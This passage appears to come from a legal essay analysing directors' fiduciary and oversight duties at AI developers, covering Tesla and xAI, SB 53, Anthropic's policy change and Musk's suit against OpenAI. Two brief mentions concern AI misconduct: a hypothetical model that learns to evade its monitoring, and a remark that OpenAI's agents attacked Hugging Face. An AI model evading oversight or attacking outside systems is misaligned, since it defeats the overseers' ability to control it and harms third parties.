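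The claim about a lost opportunity goes back to *Guth v. Loft* (1939). Charles Guth, the president of Loft, which sold sweets and soft drinks, acquired control of Pepsi-Cola for himself and used Loft's money, staff and premises to build it. The Delaware Supreme Court made him hand over his Pepsi shares to Loft. Under the rule from *Guth*, an executive may not take an opportunity for himself if his company could afford it and had an interest in it, it fell within the company's line of business, and taking it would put his interests in conflict with the company's.

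Tesla's stockholders have a plausible argument on most of these points. Their best evidence may be Musk's January 2024 post that he would prefer to build AI products outside Tesla unless he had about 25% of its votes. His lawyers could answer that a chatbot company is not in the business of making cars, and that he had been open about his plans. The allegations about staff, chips and data are simpler, because if they are true, Tesla lost resources that Musk's other companies gained. The business judgment rule would also be a poor defence if Tesla's board never decided to allow the transfers, because the rule protects decisions.

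No court has ruled on these claims. On June 13, 2024, hours after the last suit was filed, holders of 63% of Tesla's shares voted to make it a Texas corporation and approved a bylaw requiring derivative suits to be brought in Texas courts. Vice Chancellor Bonnie David enforced the bylaw and dismissed all three cases on April 13, 2026. She refused to compare Texas law with Delaware's because Tesla's shareholders had chosen where to sue. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Move to Shift Tesla Cases to Texas Puts Pressure on Delaware* (2026) reports that she had received the cases days earlier, after Musk alleged bias and the head of the court reassigned them.

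The stockholders appealed on May 13 (Bloomberg Law, *Tesla Investors Look to Revive Final Delaware Cases Against Musk*, 2026). In September they were still urging the Delaware Supreme Court to keep the cases in the state (Corso, *Tesla Investors Press Del. High Court To Keep Cases In State*, 2026).

If the plaintiffs lose the appeal, they may never get a hearing on the conflict. Tesla accepts that Delaware law governs the merits of claims from before it moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas. But on October 2, 2026, in a suit against the directors of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, a Texas judge ruled that Texas law decides who may sue on behalf of a Texas corporation, even over events from when it was incorporated in Delaware (Cooper, Hanft and Talarides, 2026, *Coinbase Ruling Showcases A Texas Reincorporation Benefit*).

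Tesla has used that law to require a 3% stake, worth tens of billions of dollars, to bring a derivative suit. A federal court upheld a similar rule at Southwest Airlines against a shareholder with 100 shares, rejecting his argument that it was unfairly retroactive, according to A&O Shearman's *Beyond DExit* (2026). SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has adopted the same 3% threshold.

Starting again in Texas would have another disadvantage. The new Section 144 does not apply to the Delaware suits, because they were pending before February 17, 2025, but it might apply to a new suit in Texas. If it did, Musk would still have to show that disinterested directors or stockholders had approved what he did, or that it was fair to Tesla.

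### A founder who wants to be first

Suppose a founder has only one company. She cuts testing of a new model from eight weeks to two because she can't bear to see a rival launch first. She owns no stake in a supplier, gets no bonus for speed, and has told her board everything.

Under Delaware law, motives other than greed can make a director disloyal. In a 1989 case about the sale of RJR Nabisco, Chancellor Allen wrote that emotions such as envy, revenge and pride could lead a director to put herself before the company. If a founder pushed her AI company to be first out of pride, a stockholder would have to show that she had put herself before the company. She could easily answer that being first brings customers, revenue and good engineers, so the business judgment rule would almost certainly protect her.

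Musk's alleged conduct could face much stricter review even if it never made any product less safe. That stricter review makes sense if the purpose of the rule is to stop leaders from taking from their investors. The rule does little for people worried about a race between AI companies, because a founder who sincerely wants to win that race for her stockholders has no conflict of interest.

### The same people on two boards

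Someone who sits on the boards of both a parent organisation and its subsidiary owes full loyalty to each. In the leading case, *Weinberger*, a conglomerate called Signal owned just over half of UOP and wanted to buy the rest. Two men who sat on both boards used UOP's information to work out that any price up to $24 a share would be a good investment for Signal. Signal paid $21, and UOP's independent directors never saw the study. The Delaware Supreme Court found the deal unfair and refused to relax the duties of people who serve on two boards.

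The same problem would arise at OpenAI if the Foundation and the company made a deal with each other, such as issuing new shares to the Foundation or changing their contract on safety approvals. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. The Foundation chooses the company's directors, so it counts as a controlling stockholder under Section 144. To use the safe harbor without a vote of the other investors or proof of fairness, the company would need a committee of disinterested directors. Directors who sit on both boards probably wouldn't qualify.

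A model's release is different because the Foundation isn't buying or selling anything. An investor who thought the board had delayed a launch for the charity's sake would also face the certificate's rule that the board consider only the mission on safety questions.

A critic who thought the board had launched too soon could point to the extra shares that the Foundation will receive if OpenAI's share price rises at least tenfold. Other stockholders don't share that benefit, but the directors don't receive the shares personally, and one launch may have little effect on whether the price rises that far. Evidence that some of the directors who sit on both boards personally owned shares in the company would be stronger. Section 365(c) permits such ownership by directors of a benefit corporation, but it does not apply to directors of a charity.

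## When does ignoring a danger stop being a protected choice?

Ignoring a danger stops being a protected choice when directors know they have a duty to watch for it or act on it, and do neither. Directors can lose the business judgment rule's protection this way even without a conflict of interest, so oversight claims are the main option for a stockholder suing an otherwise disinterested board over safety. Most of these claims fail, and they are most likely to succeed when the directors also let the company break a law. Since January 2026, a California statute has required the largest AI developers to comply with safety frameworks they write themselves.

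### No system, or no response

For a long time Delaware directors could assume that their employees were obeying the law. In 1963 the state's Supreme Court rejected a suit over antitrust violations at Allis-Chalmers, a machinery manufacturer, ruling that directors with no grounds for suspicion did not have to run a "corporate system of espionage".

Chancellor Allen read that ruling narrowly in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996), where he was deciding whether to approve a settlement between stockholders and directors. Employees of Caremark, a healthcare company, had allegedly paid for referrals of Medicare and Medicaid patients, which federal law forbids. Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a reporting system that gives them timely information about the company's legal compliance and business performance. But only a "sustained or systematic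 failure" to oversee the company would make them liable, and he called such a claim possibly the hardest to win in corporation law.

The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's test in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties, mainly because its staff failed to report suspicious transactions. Under the test, directors are liable if they utterly failed to set up any reporting system, or if they had one and consciously failed to monitor it. Plaintiffs usually try to prove a conscious failure with "red flags", warnings that reached the board and that it chose to ignore. Either way, plaintiffs must show that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty.

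AmSouth's directors won. Regulators had ordered an outside review of the bank's anti-money-laundering programme, and the accounting firm KPMG, which carried it out, found that a compliance officer briefed the board every year, a nineteen-person department worked on the problem, and a board committee checked the programme every quarter. The programme had plainly failed, but the directors had tried to make it work, and the court would not treat a bad outcome as proof of bad faith.

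The justices also classified a bad-faith failure of oversight as a breach of the duty of loyalty. Exculpation therefore protects a director who carelessly skims a safety report, but not one who deliberately avoids receiving any. But the directors of the hypothetical company that rushed its launch would be liable only if they had neglected safety for a long time, or had known they had to act on it and failed to.

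### Ice cream, a cancer drug and an airliner

For years after *Stone*, oversight claims nearly always failed. That changed somewhat with the Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a case about Blue Bell, a company that made almost nothing but ice cream. In 2015 its products gave people listeria, a bacterial infection, and three died. The company recalled all its products, laid off more than a third of its workers and had to accept new investment that diluted its stockholders.

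Government inspectors had been finding problems at Blue Bell's plants since 2009, and the company's own tests came back positive for listeria five times in 2013 and ten times in 2014. Managers knew this, but a stockholder who requested the board's records found that the minutes never mentioned it. The directors met in January 2014, days after a laboratory had twice reported probable listeria, and apparently heard nothing about it. In September they learned that an outside audit of sanitation had gone well. They first discussed the contamination in February 2015, two days after the recalls began.

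The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit because Blue Bell had safety manuals, outside auditors and regular government inspections. The Supreme Court reversed. Chief Justice Strine reasoned that these showed that managers followed routine rules, but not whether the board monitored food safety. The board had no committee for the subject, no schedule for discussing it, and no rule about what managers had to report. Food safety was "essential and mission critical" at a company that sold only ice cream, so the directors had to make some effort to stay informed about it.

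The ruling only let the case continue. The parties settled in 2020 for $60 million, which went to the company and not to the victims' families.

Clovis Oncology, a drug developer with nothing yet on the market, did have a reporting system. Its stockholders alleged that the directors saw reports showing that managers were exaggerating how well a lung cancer drug worked, by counting patients whose improvement had not met the clinical trial's rules, and that the directors let the exaggeration continue. The Court of Chancery allowed the claim to proceed in October 2019. According to Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* (2026), the judge applied the reasoning of *Marchand* to the company's compliance with drug regulation. An AI developer could be in a similar position if its directors knew it was misreporting the results of safety tests required by statute.

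The closest precedent for an AI launch is probably the stockholder suit against Boeing's directors. Boeing had developed the 737 MAX quickly to compete with a new Airbus. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Patrick Meson, a lawyer at an investment bank, notes that Boeing's board had no committee responsible for airplane safety, received no regular safety reports and failed to act after the first crash. The Court of Chancery let the stockholders' claim proceed in 2021 even though federal regulators had certified the plane. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

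In January 2023 Vice Chancellor Laster extended the duty to officers. McDonald's head of human resources, David Fairhurst, had allegedly ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and harassed employees himself. Laster ruled that officers must watch for danger within their own area of responsibility and report serious warnings to their superiors. He refused to dismiss the claim against Fairhurst, but weeks later he dismissed the claims against the directors, who had responded to the warnings with new policies and training.

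At an AI developer, this duty would apply to executives such as the head of safety or the head of research. If engineers tell one of these executives that a model has learned to evade its monitoring, and the executive keeps that from the board, he is more exposed to liability than directors who never heard about it. A stockholder would still have to show that he acted in bad faith, and overcome the board's control of the claim.

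### Business risk and legal risk

The Blue Bell, Clovis and Boeing cases involved products that federal agencies regulated. SolarWinds, a software company, had no comparable regulator for its main danger, cyberattacks. Attackers tampered with its software updates and used them to enter the networks of thousands of customers, including several federal agencies. SolarWinds stockholders alleged that the full board never discussed cybersecurity in the more than two years before the attack became public.

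Vice Chancellor Glasscock accepted that cybersecurity was critical to such a company but dismissed the suit in September 2022, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed. Two board committees were responsible for cybersecurity, so the board had not utterly failed to set up a system for overseeing it, even if the committees had reported badly. The stockholders cited official guidance on cybersecurity, but they had not shown that the directors let the company break any law, and it was the attackers who had committed the crime.

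Stanford Law School's essay concludes that Delaware courts have not held directors liable for failing to monitor a pure business risk without bad faith.

Chancellor Chandler's worry about hindsight in the Citigroup case is a good reason for courts not to review a board's decision to accept a risk it considered. It is a weaker reason to protect a board that received no reports, because a judge can check the minutes for any mention of safety without deciding how much testing was enough. The SolarWinds plaintiffs came close to such a case but lost, partly because the board had oversight committees.

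Under this distinction, the danger of an AI model helping criminals break into networks is mostly a business risk unless a statute covers it. Voluntary standards do not change that. Stanford Law School's essay treats the best-known one, the risk management framework from the American government's standards agency, NIST, as evidence of good practice that a board may decline to follow. It also says that no court has yet classed the safety of self-improving AI systems as mission critical. A court might well do so after a disaster with many deaths, since *Marchand* relied on consumer safety as well as legal compliance, but a stockholder would have a stronger case with a statute to cite.

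### Breaking the law for profit

In April 2010 an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine killed 29 workers, and stockholders accused the company's leaders of failing to monitor mine safety. When Alpha Natural Resources agreed to buy Massey, the stockholders asked Strine, then a vice chancellor, to stop the merger because Massey had not secured the value of these claims. Potter Anderson's *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation* (2011) reports that he declined.

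But his opinion contains the clearest statement of a rule that applies to every Delaware company: "Delaware law does not charter law breakers." The state lets people form corporations only for lawful business, so a director cannot be loyal to a corporation by knowingly making it earn money illegally. The business judgment rule lets a board make almost any tradeoff, but the board may not choose to break the law because the expected profit exceeds the fine.

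Suppose a test required by law would take an AI company another six weeks and cost it $100 million in sales, while the maximum penalty for skipping the test is $1 million. Directors who knowingly skipped it would breach their duty of loyalty, even though the company would come out $99 million ahead. A stockholder might struggle to prove damages if the company did profit, but she could ask a court to stop the practice. If an accident or a larger penalty followed, she could seek repayment of the loss from the directors.

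A pending case about Regions Bank has very similar facts. In early 2019 the bank's deputy general counsel warned managers that it was charging illegal overdraft fees. That November he sent a draft legal complaint, which the board reviewed. The directors hired a lawyer to investigate, but the bank kept charging the fees until July 2021. The federal consumer finance regulator found that Regions had known the practice was illegal and had delayed changing it until the bank could replace the revenue. The bank paid $191 million in 2022 without admitting the findings.

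Katherine Brewer, a stockholder, sued to recover that money, and in September 2025 Chancellor McCormick let the case proceed. She concluded that nine of the fourteen directors faced a substantial likelihood of liability, as she recounted in her later order in *Brewer v. Turner*. The whistleblower's complaint was the critical red flag, and the regulator's finding of intentional delay supported the inference of bad faith. Frank Reynolds (2025), a legal journalist, reports that she refused to certify an early appeal, and the Delaware Supreme Court declined to hear one that December.

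Regions could become a model for suits against AI developers. If a safety engineer told the board that a planned release would break the law, and the board hired a lawyer but delayed fixing the problem until after the launch, a stockholder could plead almost the same case. Reincorporating in Texas or Nevada would not help the developer much, because both states' protective statutes make an exception for knowing violations of law. Section 365(c) would not help much either, because it excuses a failure to balance interests but not a knowing breach of the law.

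A merger can still end such a claim. Alpha bought Massey in 2011, and the Delaware Court of Chancery later dismissed the stockholders' suit because they had lost the right to sue on Massey's behalf when they gave up their shares. Investors in an AI start-up could lose an oversight claim the same way if a larger company bought the start-up.

### When a safety framework becomes law

Until 2026, an American AI developer that ignored its own safety framework mostly risked embarrassment and lawsuits from people it had misled. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) changed this. Governor Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

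*SB 53* (2025) covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines roughly as risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must explain how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews both before releasing a model.

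The duty to comply matters most for an oversight claim. A developer that violates its own framework breaks the law, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Developers must also publish a report on each new frontier model, tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days (24 hours if lives are in immediate danger), and avoid misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk.

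SB 53 also makes it harder for directors to plead ignorance. Large developers must give their safety staff an anonymous channel for reporting dangers or violations, and must share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. In effect, the statute requires part of the monitoring system that Blue Bell lacked. Sarah Abrams (2025), in the D&O Diary, a blog about directors' liability, expects plaintiffs to compare what companies publish under the law with what their boards knew.

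SB 53 does not set a minimum level of safety. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains that the law creates no new liability for the harm AI systems cause and concentrates on transparency and risk management. A board may choose and change its danger thresholds, its tests and the length of those tests. If a change is material, the developer must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

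Suppose the invented company's framework promises eight weeks of testing for any model that can attack computer networks. If the directors vote to launch after two weeks without changing the framework, they have knowingly broken the law, and a stockholder can cite Massey. The same launch would be an ordinary business decision if they first rewrote the framework to require only two weeks. The company would have to publish its reasons for the change, possibly after the model was already on sale.

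New York has followed California. *The new frontier*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, dates the state's RAISE Act to December 19, 2025, and describes a March 2026 amendment that brought it close to SB 53. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). After that date, a developer that breaks its framework could violate both states' laws.

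The European Union's AI Act goes further. Since August 2, 2025, companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe have had to test them, assess and reduce their "systemic risks", protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to fine violators on August 2, 2026, up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A board cannot remove these duties by editing its policy. It has some freedom in how it carries them out, but if it shortened testing to protect sales, a regulator could find the remaining tests inadequate. A Delaware judge would probably treat a knowing breach of the European rules much like a knowing breach of American ones.

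### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pausing if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026. Under it, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026).

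A stockholder who objected would almost certainly lose. The old promise was the company's own policy, and a board can change a policy for any rational reason. Anthropic's directors could argue that a pause by one careful developer would only let less careful rivals overtake it, and a judge would not decide whether they were right. The safe harbor for public benefit corporations would probably protect the decision too.

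SB 53 had been in force for eight weeks by then, but it probably made little difference. The duty to comply applies to the framework a company publishes to satisfy the statute. Anthropic had published a separate document for that purpose in December 2025, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and had described the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Even if the pause promise had been in the statutory framework, the board could have removed it by publishing the new version and its reasons for the change.

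The result would have been different if Anthropic had left the promise to pause in place and secretly ignored it. Each failure to pause would have been a violation if the promise had been in the statutory framework. Even if it had been only in the voluntary policy, the company could still have broken SB 53's ban on misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. Directors who knew of either violation would have lost the protection of the business judgment rule.

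So the law is much harder on a developer that breaks a safety promise than on one that withdraws it, and it hardly affects a developer that never made one. This gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague. A promise of "appropriate" testing is hard to break, and a stockholder would struggle to show that the directors knew they were breaking it. The duty to publish a justification adds some pressure in the other direction, since a company has to defend withdrawing a promise in public, as Anthropic did. But that pressure comes from customers, employees and the press, not from courts.

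### Can a jury verdict create a duty to monitor?

SB 53's frameworks deal with catastrophes, so they don't cover many of the harms that people already blame on AI products, such as damage to a teenager's mental health. Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis argues in *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026) that ordinary lawsuits can address these harms.

His main example is *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms*. On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for designing addictive products that harmed a teenage user, and awarded $4.2 million against Meta and $1.8 million against YouTube. The plaintiff blamed features such as infinite scrolling and autoplay. In internal documents, employees described addiction as a goal of the product.

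Gadinis reasons that when a jury finds a design feature unreasonably dangerous, the company faces external legal exposure that its board cannot dismiss as an ordinary business risk. Consumer safety then becomes mission critical, and the board must monitor it as Blue Bell's board should have monitored food safety. He compares the verdict to the cybersecurity rules that federal securities regulators adopted in 2023, after the SolarWinds attack.

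He sees the same pattern in *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's GPT-4o model fostered psychological dependency and that the company overrode its safety team's request for more testing time to launch before a competitor. If directors knew of such a request and the danger behind it, a stockholder could call the request a red flag.

The comparison with the securities rules is the weak part of the argument. Those rules impose definite duties on every listed company. A negligence verdict establishes that one product harmed one person, and the company must then work out what reasonable care requires. Nearly every large manufacturer sometimes loses product cases. If each loss turned a business risk into a legal one, the distinction that protected SolarWinds' directors would barely exist.

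The sum, $4.2 million, was also small for Meta, which earns that much in less than 15 minutes, so the verdict matters mainly as a test case for many similar claims. Because K.G.M. was a suit against Meta and YouTube, it imposed no duty on the directors of OpenAI or Anthropic, although it may have served as a warning to them.

Earlier law gives Gadinis limited support. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) argues that *Marchand* was no "sea change" in oversight duties. A defence lawyer would add that Blue Bell sold one product, while Meta and Alphabet sell many. Stanford Law School's essay rejects that distinction where one AI system underlies all of a company's products, since a single failure would then spread to all of them.

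General Motors is a more awkward precedent for Gadinis. Its customers died, and it paid fines, damages and punitive damages, yet the Court of Chancery dismissed the oversight claim in 2015 because GM had a system for reporting risks to its board and the plaintiffs merely wanted a better one. The case shows how little a board may have to do to satisfy its duty to monitor, though it doesn't show that product safety falls outside that duty.

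The verdict is therefore more useful to a stockholder as a warning to the board than as a source of law. A board that has read about K.G.M., knows that teenagers use its chatbot and still asks for no information about them would have a weak defense after a series of deaths. But Gadinis himself says the duty of oversight requires attention without dictating conclusions. If the directors received a report every quarter and kept the risky feature anyway, the business judgment rule would probably protect them, as long as they didn't know the feature was illegal.

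### What the board's records would have to show

Directors do not have to understand how a model works. Meson, drawing on a paper by the law professor Pierluigi Matera, describes the court's inquiry as one into process and documents, with no test of technical mastery. The directors of an AI developer would probably win if their records showed most of the following:

- A committee or the full board discussed safety on a fixed schedule, and the minutes mention it even in quiet periods.
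- Managers had standing instructions to report failed tests, serious incidents, staff complaints and any departure from the safety framework.
- After each serious warning, the directors asked questions, chose a response and later checked whether managers had carried it out.
- Before a release, someone competent had confirmed that it complied with the framework, or the board had already amended the framework.

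Records like these would defeat most claims even if the directors chose poorly. Zeberkiewicz and Greco (2020) also concluded from *Marchand* that boards must document both their discussions and what they did afterwards.

The directors would be in serious trouble if the records showed any of these:

- Months or years of minutes with no discussion of safety, or only good news while bad results stopped with the managers, as at Blue Bell.
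- A warning that the company was breaking a statute or its statutory framework, followed by a decision to wait until after the launch.
- A safety committee that existed on paper but seldom met and never followed up. At Kandi Technologies, a maker of electric-vehicle parts, the audit committee had received years of warnings from auditors, and in 2020 the Court of Chancery refused to accept what it called the trappings of oversight.
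- Official inquiries that the board knew about and did nothing to answer. AmerisourceBergen's directors allegedly ignored years of warnings about an illegal drug-repackaging business, including a subpoena from the Department of Justice. The penalties came to $885 million, and the claim against the directors survived dismissal.

A stockholder can usually get these records even under the 2025 limits on inspection. Sparse records leave the plaintiff with nothing to quote in most suits over a business decision, but in an oversight suit they can hurt the directors, because the stockholder is trying to prove that the board did not discuss safety.

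Anthropic's safety and risk committee would almost certainly defeat a claim that its board had no system for overseeing safety. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, but the Foundation's board and the company's board overlap so much that the committee would probably defeat the same claim there. A stockholder would have a better chance arguing that directors ignored warnings. OpenAI's directors could hardly claim to have had no warning after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

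## How much deference do the directors of a charity get?

Directors of a charitable corporation get about as much deference as a company's directors when they make an honest decision within the charity's purpose. They get less when a decision threatens that purpose, and almost none on whether to follow the fixed terms of a donor's gift. These rules matter to OpenAI because a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls its business. Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's turn towards profit could have tested them, but it failed in May 2026 because he had sued too late, and no court has decided whether OpenAI betrayed its mission.

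### Corporation or trust

The trustees of a charitable trust hold its property for the purpose its founder set, and they must carry out that purpose as written. A charitable corporation's directors decide how best to pursue the purpose in its certificate of incorporation.

The leading Delaware decision on how closely courts should supervise such a board is the state Supreme Court's *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991). Fred M. Kirby set up a family foundation in 1931 as a Delaware corporation. By 1985 his grandson, also called Fred, ran it. About 80% of its assets were shares in Alleghany, a company the younger Fred also chaired, and federal tax law gave the foundation until 1986 to get rid of most of them. Alleghany offered to take the shares in exchange for American Express stock, with both valued at market prices. The foundation's four directors, the younger Fred and his three siblings, approved the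 swap. All four personally owned large blocks of Alleghany stock, and they never asked an investment bank whether the deal was fair to the foundation.

Delaware's attorney general wanted the court to judge the swap under trust law, which forbids almost all self-dealing by trustees. The justices instead applied corporate law's more flexible rules, because the founder could have set up a trust but had chosen a corporation. Under those rules, an independent committee could have approved the swap, but every director had a stake in it, so the directors had to meet the entire fairness test. The court found the deal fair.

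The justices wrote that courts cannot second-guess the wisdom of a charity's directors on ordinary decisions, any more than they can question a company's business judgment. Fred had secretly made his wife and children the foundation's voting members, and together they had removed his siblings from the board. The trial judge remarked on "a lack of brotherly regard", but the siblings lost because Fred owed his duties to the foundation, not to them. The foundation's assets had grown from $15 million to $195 million while he ran it.

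The justices also said that the people who run a charity have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets", and that any action that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to those goals exceeds the corporation's legal powers. This limit has no real equivalent in business, where a company's stated purpose is usually any lawful activity, so its directors can hardly exceed it.

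The Delaware Supreme Court cited *Stern v. Lucy Webb Hayes* (1974), in which a federal judge in Washington described corporate standards as the modern trend for charities. Patients had sued a hospital's trustees, who had left large sums of its money in accounts that paid little or no interest, at banks where some trustees had ties. Although its directors were called trustees, the hospital was a corporation, so the judge applied corporate law. He still found that the trustees had breached their duties, because they had barely supervised the money.

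Section 5231 of California's Corporations Code sets a similar standard. Directors must act in good faith, in what they believe to be the charity's best interests, and with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, including reasonable inquiry. Directors who meet this standard are not personally liable, even if their decision defeats the charity's purpose. A separate section covers self-dealing. Section 5231 applies to charities incorporated in California, but the OpenAI Foundation is a Delaware corporation, so a court reviewing its directors' conduct would probably start from *Oberly*.

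Delaware judges do apply the business judgment rule to charities in practice. Potter Anderson's *Bishop Gassis v. Corkery* describes a 2014 case in which a charity's board had removed a bishop as a director after conflicts over policy and personality. The Court of Chancery presumed that the directors had used valid business judgment, and the bishop had no evidence to rebut this. The court also ruled that the directors owed their duties to the charity's beneficiaries, not to each other. If the OpenAI Foundation's board removed a director over a disagreement about safety, it could expect the same deference, whichever side the director was on.

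### How much room a purpose leaves

Suppose a donor gives an AI charity $10 million solely for testing models for dangerous cyber capabilities. If the directors spend the money on chips, a judge can find a breach just by comparing the terms of the gift with the accounts. An honest belief that the chips would do more good is no defence.

Suppose another donor gives $10 million and asks only that the charity use it to benefit humanity. The directors could buy chips, hire testers or start a company, and defend any of these choices as serving that purpose. To overrule them, a judge would have to decide what benefits humanity.

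OpenAI's purpose was broad from the start and became broader in 2020. Under its 2015 certificate, the nonprofit would fund research, development and distribution of AI technology, and would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". The amended certificate of 2020 changed the purpose to ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and committed the nonprofit only to seek to distribute the technology when applicable. Even the older wording left the directors to judge when open sourcing was applicable.

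A critic of a rushed launch would have trouble relying on *Oberly*'s special duty when the charity's purpose is to benefit humanity. If the Foundation's safety committee let the company release a model after two weeks of testing, the critic would have to show a palpable threat to that purpose. The committee would answer that the model also helps doctors and programmers. If competent experts disagreed about the danger, a judge would probably leave the decision alone. The critic would have a much stronger case with a written warning from the committee's own advisers that the model would probably help someone cause mass deaths.

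*Oberly* is more useful against directors with personal stakes. The court treated the Kirbys' Alleghany shares as a conflict because the shares could have led them to favour Alleghany over the foundation. A Foundation director who owned shares in OpenAI's business would likewise have a conflict in any deal between the Foundation and the business. A court might extend that reasoning to a launch, because a launch could raise the value of the director's shares while endangering the public, whom a charity's directors serve. In an ordinary company, shares align directors with the stockholders they serve.

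### What Musk claimed

The main source for the history of the dispute is FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a ruling by Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in federal court in California. Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. Musk gave it about $38 million, mostly in quarterly payments of $5 million, plus $12.7 million for office rent, which he paid until September 2020. OpenAI (2025) put its total charitable contributions from 2016 to 2020 at about $133 million, of which Musk supplied more than a quarter.

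By 2017 the founders had realised that donations would not pay for the computing power they wanted. Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, while the others seemed to favour a for-profit affiliate. That September he told them to go off on their own or continue as a nonprofit, and he refused to fund OpenAI further until they committed to stay. Altman replied the next day that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" In November, after a meeting with Musk, Brockman wrote in his private files that he did not want to declare a commitment to the nonprofit: "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (He meant a benefit corporation.)

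Musk left the board in February 2018. A year later OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary, and it moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property there. Microsoft invested $1 billion in the subsidiary in July 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023.

Musk sued in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew the case in June, the day before a hearing, and sued again in federal court in August. He and xAI eventually made 26 claims against OpenAI and its leaders. The judge dismissed about half of them early on, and Musk abandoned others. He dropped his fraud claims days before trial, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*.

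Musk took two claims against OpenAI's side to trial. He claimed that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust by breaking the terms on which he gave it money, and that Altman and Brockman had been unjustly enriched, meaning they had made fortunes they had no right to keep. Brockman testified that his stake was worth about $30 billion. Musk also accused Microsoft of helping with the breach. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that he wanted damages paid to OpenAI's charitable arm and Altman removed from the board.

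### The refused injunction

In late 2024, when OpenAI planned to remove its business from the nonprofit's control, Musk asked Gonzalez Rogers for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have blocked the plan until trial. At the hearing, she called the case "billionaires vs. billionaires" and asked why Musk had given tens of millions of dollars without a written contract. Musk's lawyer answered that Musk's relationship with Altman had been "built on trust", according to Fortune (2025).

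She refused the order in March 2025 because whether anyone had created a charitable trust "remains a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She found the founders' emails "highly suggestive", but they did not show that Musk would probably win. She also saw evidence implying that Musk had once considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company himself.

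But Fortune also reports that the judge thought the balance of fairness "would certainly tip toward plaintiffs" if the donations had created a trust. Joseph Grundfest, a Stanford law professor quoted in NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025), read the ruling to mean that there might well be a trust and a serious flaw in OpenAI's plan, but that the judge needed more evidence before taking the extreme step of an injunction. She offered an early trial instead, and OpenAI dropped the plan that May.

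Geeta Kohli Tewari, a professor at Delaware Law School, was more sceptical of Musk's case. She told Fortune that a donor without a binding contract can no more control a nonprofit's choices than a parent can choose a grown child's career. The comparison fits an unconditional gift but fits a restricted one poorly, because a donor can create a trust without a commercial contract by making clear what the money is for. The case therefore depended on whether Musk had done that.

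### Can a donor sue?

For a long time, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. That changed with *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), in which a minority of trustees sued to stop the majority from turning their college into a conventional medical school. The California Supreme Court let them sue, partly because an attorney general cannot practically police every charity. To protect charities from harassing suits by the general public, it required private plaintiffs to have a "special interest" in the trust.

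The law is less settled on whether a donor has that interest. In 2005, a California appeals court let a foundation sue over a professorship in heart and chest surgery that it had paid for at UCLA. The foundation alleged that the university had failed to appoint someone qualified. Gonzalez Rogers relied on that case and on the Restatement (Third) of Trusts, an influential summary of the law by legal scholars and judges. The Restatement lists the person who created a trust among those who can enforce it.

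OpenAI answered that no California court had adopted the Restatement's rule, and that under *Holt* a donor needs a definite interest in the property, such as a right to get it back. The UCLA donor's gift was to pass to another medical school if UCLA broke the terms, while Musk's money had no such condition. OpenAI also pointed out that Musk had given indirectly, first through YC.org, a nonprofit that collected gifts for OpenAI before OpenAI had its own tax-exempt status, and later through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund takes an immediate tax deduction but gives up ownership of the money and can only advise the fund on where to send it.

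In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers rejected both arguments. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, she found that Musk did not lose his right to sue by giving through an intermediary. According to FindLaw's text of the order, nobody had identified a case in which the intermediaries failed to pass his money on.

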